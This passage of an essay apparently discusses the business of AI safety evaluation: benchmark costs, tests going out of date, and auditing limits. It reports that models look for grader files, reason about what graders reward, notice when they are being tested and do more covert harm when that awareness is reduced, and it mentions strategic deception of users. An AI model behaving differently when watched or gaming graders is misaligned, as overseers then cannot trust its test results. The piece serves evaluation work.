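Apollo Research became a for-profit company only in January 2026, so it's too early to tell whether investors and Watcher's customers will change what it publishes. In 2024, it was working on interpretability, governance and tests for deception (Apollo Research, 2024). It had become known for showing, in a demonstration prepared for Britain's AI Safety Summit, that a language model could strategically deceive its user when under pressure. It continued to publish general work that anyone can read for free. Apollo Research's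 *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is about how people might lose control of AI and how to prepare. In June 2026, Apollo Research followed it with a map of the ways in which using AI to do AI research could lead to that loss of control.

### When a test goes out of date

A good test in finance or food safety can earn money for decades, but tests of frontier AI models don't last as long. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR had already had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, when one scoring method gave a time horizon beyond the test's reliable range.

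Harder tests cost more to build. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR reports that current agents can finish some tasks that would take a person weeks, and measuring how long a task takes a person requires someone to do it.

Suppose a programmer costs £500 a day and an evaluator wants three people to attempt each of 50 tasks. If each task takes two hours (a quarter of a working day), the attempts cost £18,750 in total. If each takes 20 working days, they cost £1.5 million. Evaluators can use fewer people or estimate the times, but then they are less sure what a score means.

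Regular updates might keep a test on sale. If the sabotage test needs a £150,000 update for every new generation of models, the evaluator has to sell the test five times per generation to pay for the update, and it still has to recover the original £600,000 from further sales. A subscription would help, because clients would pay for the updates in advance, but they'd have to believe next year's version would be worth having.

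A test can also go wrong without looking too easy if models recognise that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for the program grading them and for files with names such as "grader.py", and that reason about what the grader will reward. The rate of test awareness was 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the figures don't show how one system changed over time.

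The awareness also affects behaviour, as models did more covert harm when researchers reduced it and less when they added it. A model might therefore pass a standard test because it recognises the test. If Heron passes in March and Heron 2 does better in September, Heron 2 may be safer, or it may just be better at spotting tests. An evaluator can't tell which by repeating the same service. It has to make the test more realistic, examine the model's reasoning or find a way to suppress the awareness, all of which still need research.

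Publishing a new test can shorten its useful life, because developers can then train on its tasks. Evaluators can partly avoid this by publishing how they made the test while keeping the tasks secret. Others can then write their own version, though they will have to fund the work.

Rapid change creates a need for research, but it doesn't create customers willing to pay for it. A developer that mainly wants an outside organisation's name in its system card could keep buying an old test, and a bank might not notice that its supplier's test had stopped working two years ago. Careful developers will want better tests, because they could be badly hurt if a dangerous model passes. But they may still prefer to have their own staff develop those tests, because staff have better access and don't share the results with competitors.

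In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" frontier developers is premature. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra points out that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether a more powerful AI would work against the people in charge of it. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has merely taught their models to do well on them. Companies also don't make the kind of structured safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute.

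If Cotra is right, an evaluator that starts selling a standard audit for loss of control now will be selling a method that nobody has shown to work. But some parts of an audit are ready for routine use because they don't require solving the harder scientific problem. An outsider can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it tested the version it released, and whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs.

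Assurance for companies that merely use AI will probably remain mostly a repeatable service. The arithmetic in a New York City bias audit stays valid as chatbots improve. A bank that changes its loan software needs a new audit, but the auditor can often run the same calculations on new data. An auditor can build a profitable business this way without publishing any research. That approach would no longer be enough if the bank replaced its loan model with an AI agent that chose its own questions for applicants.
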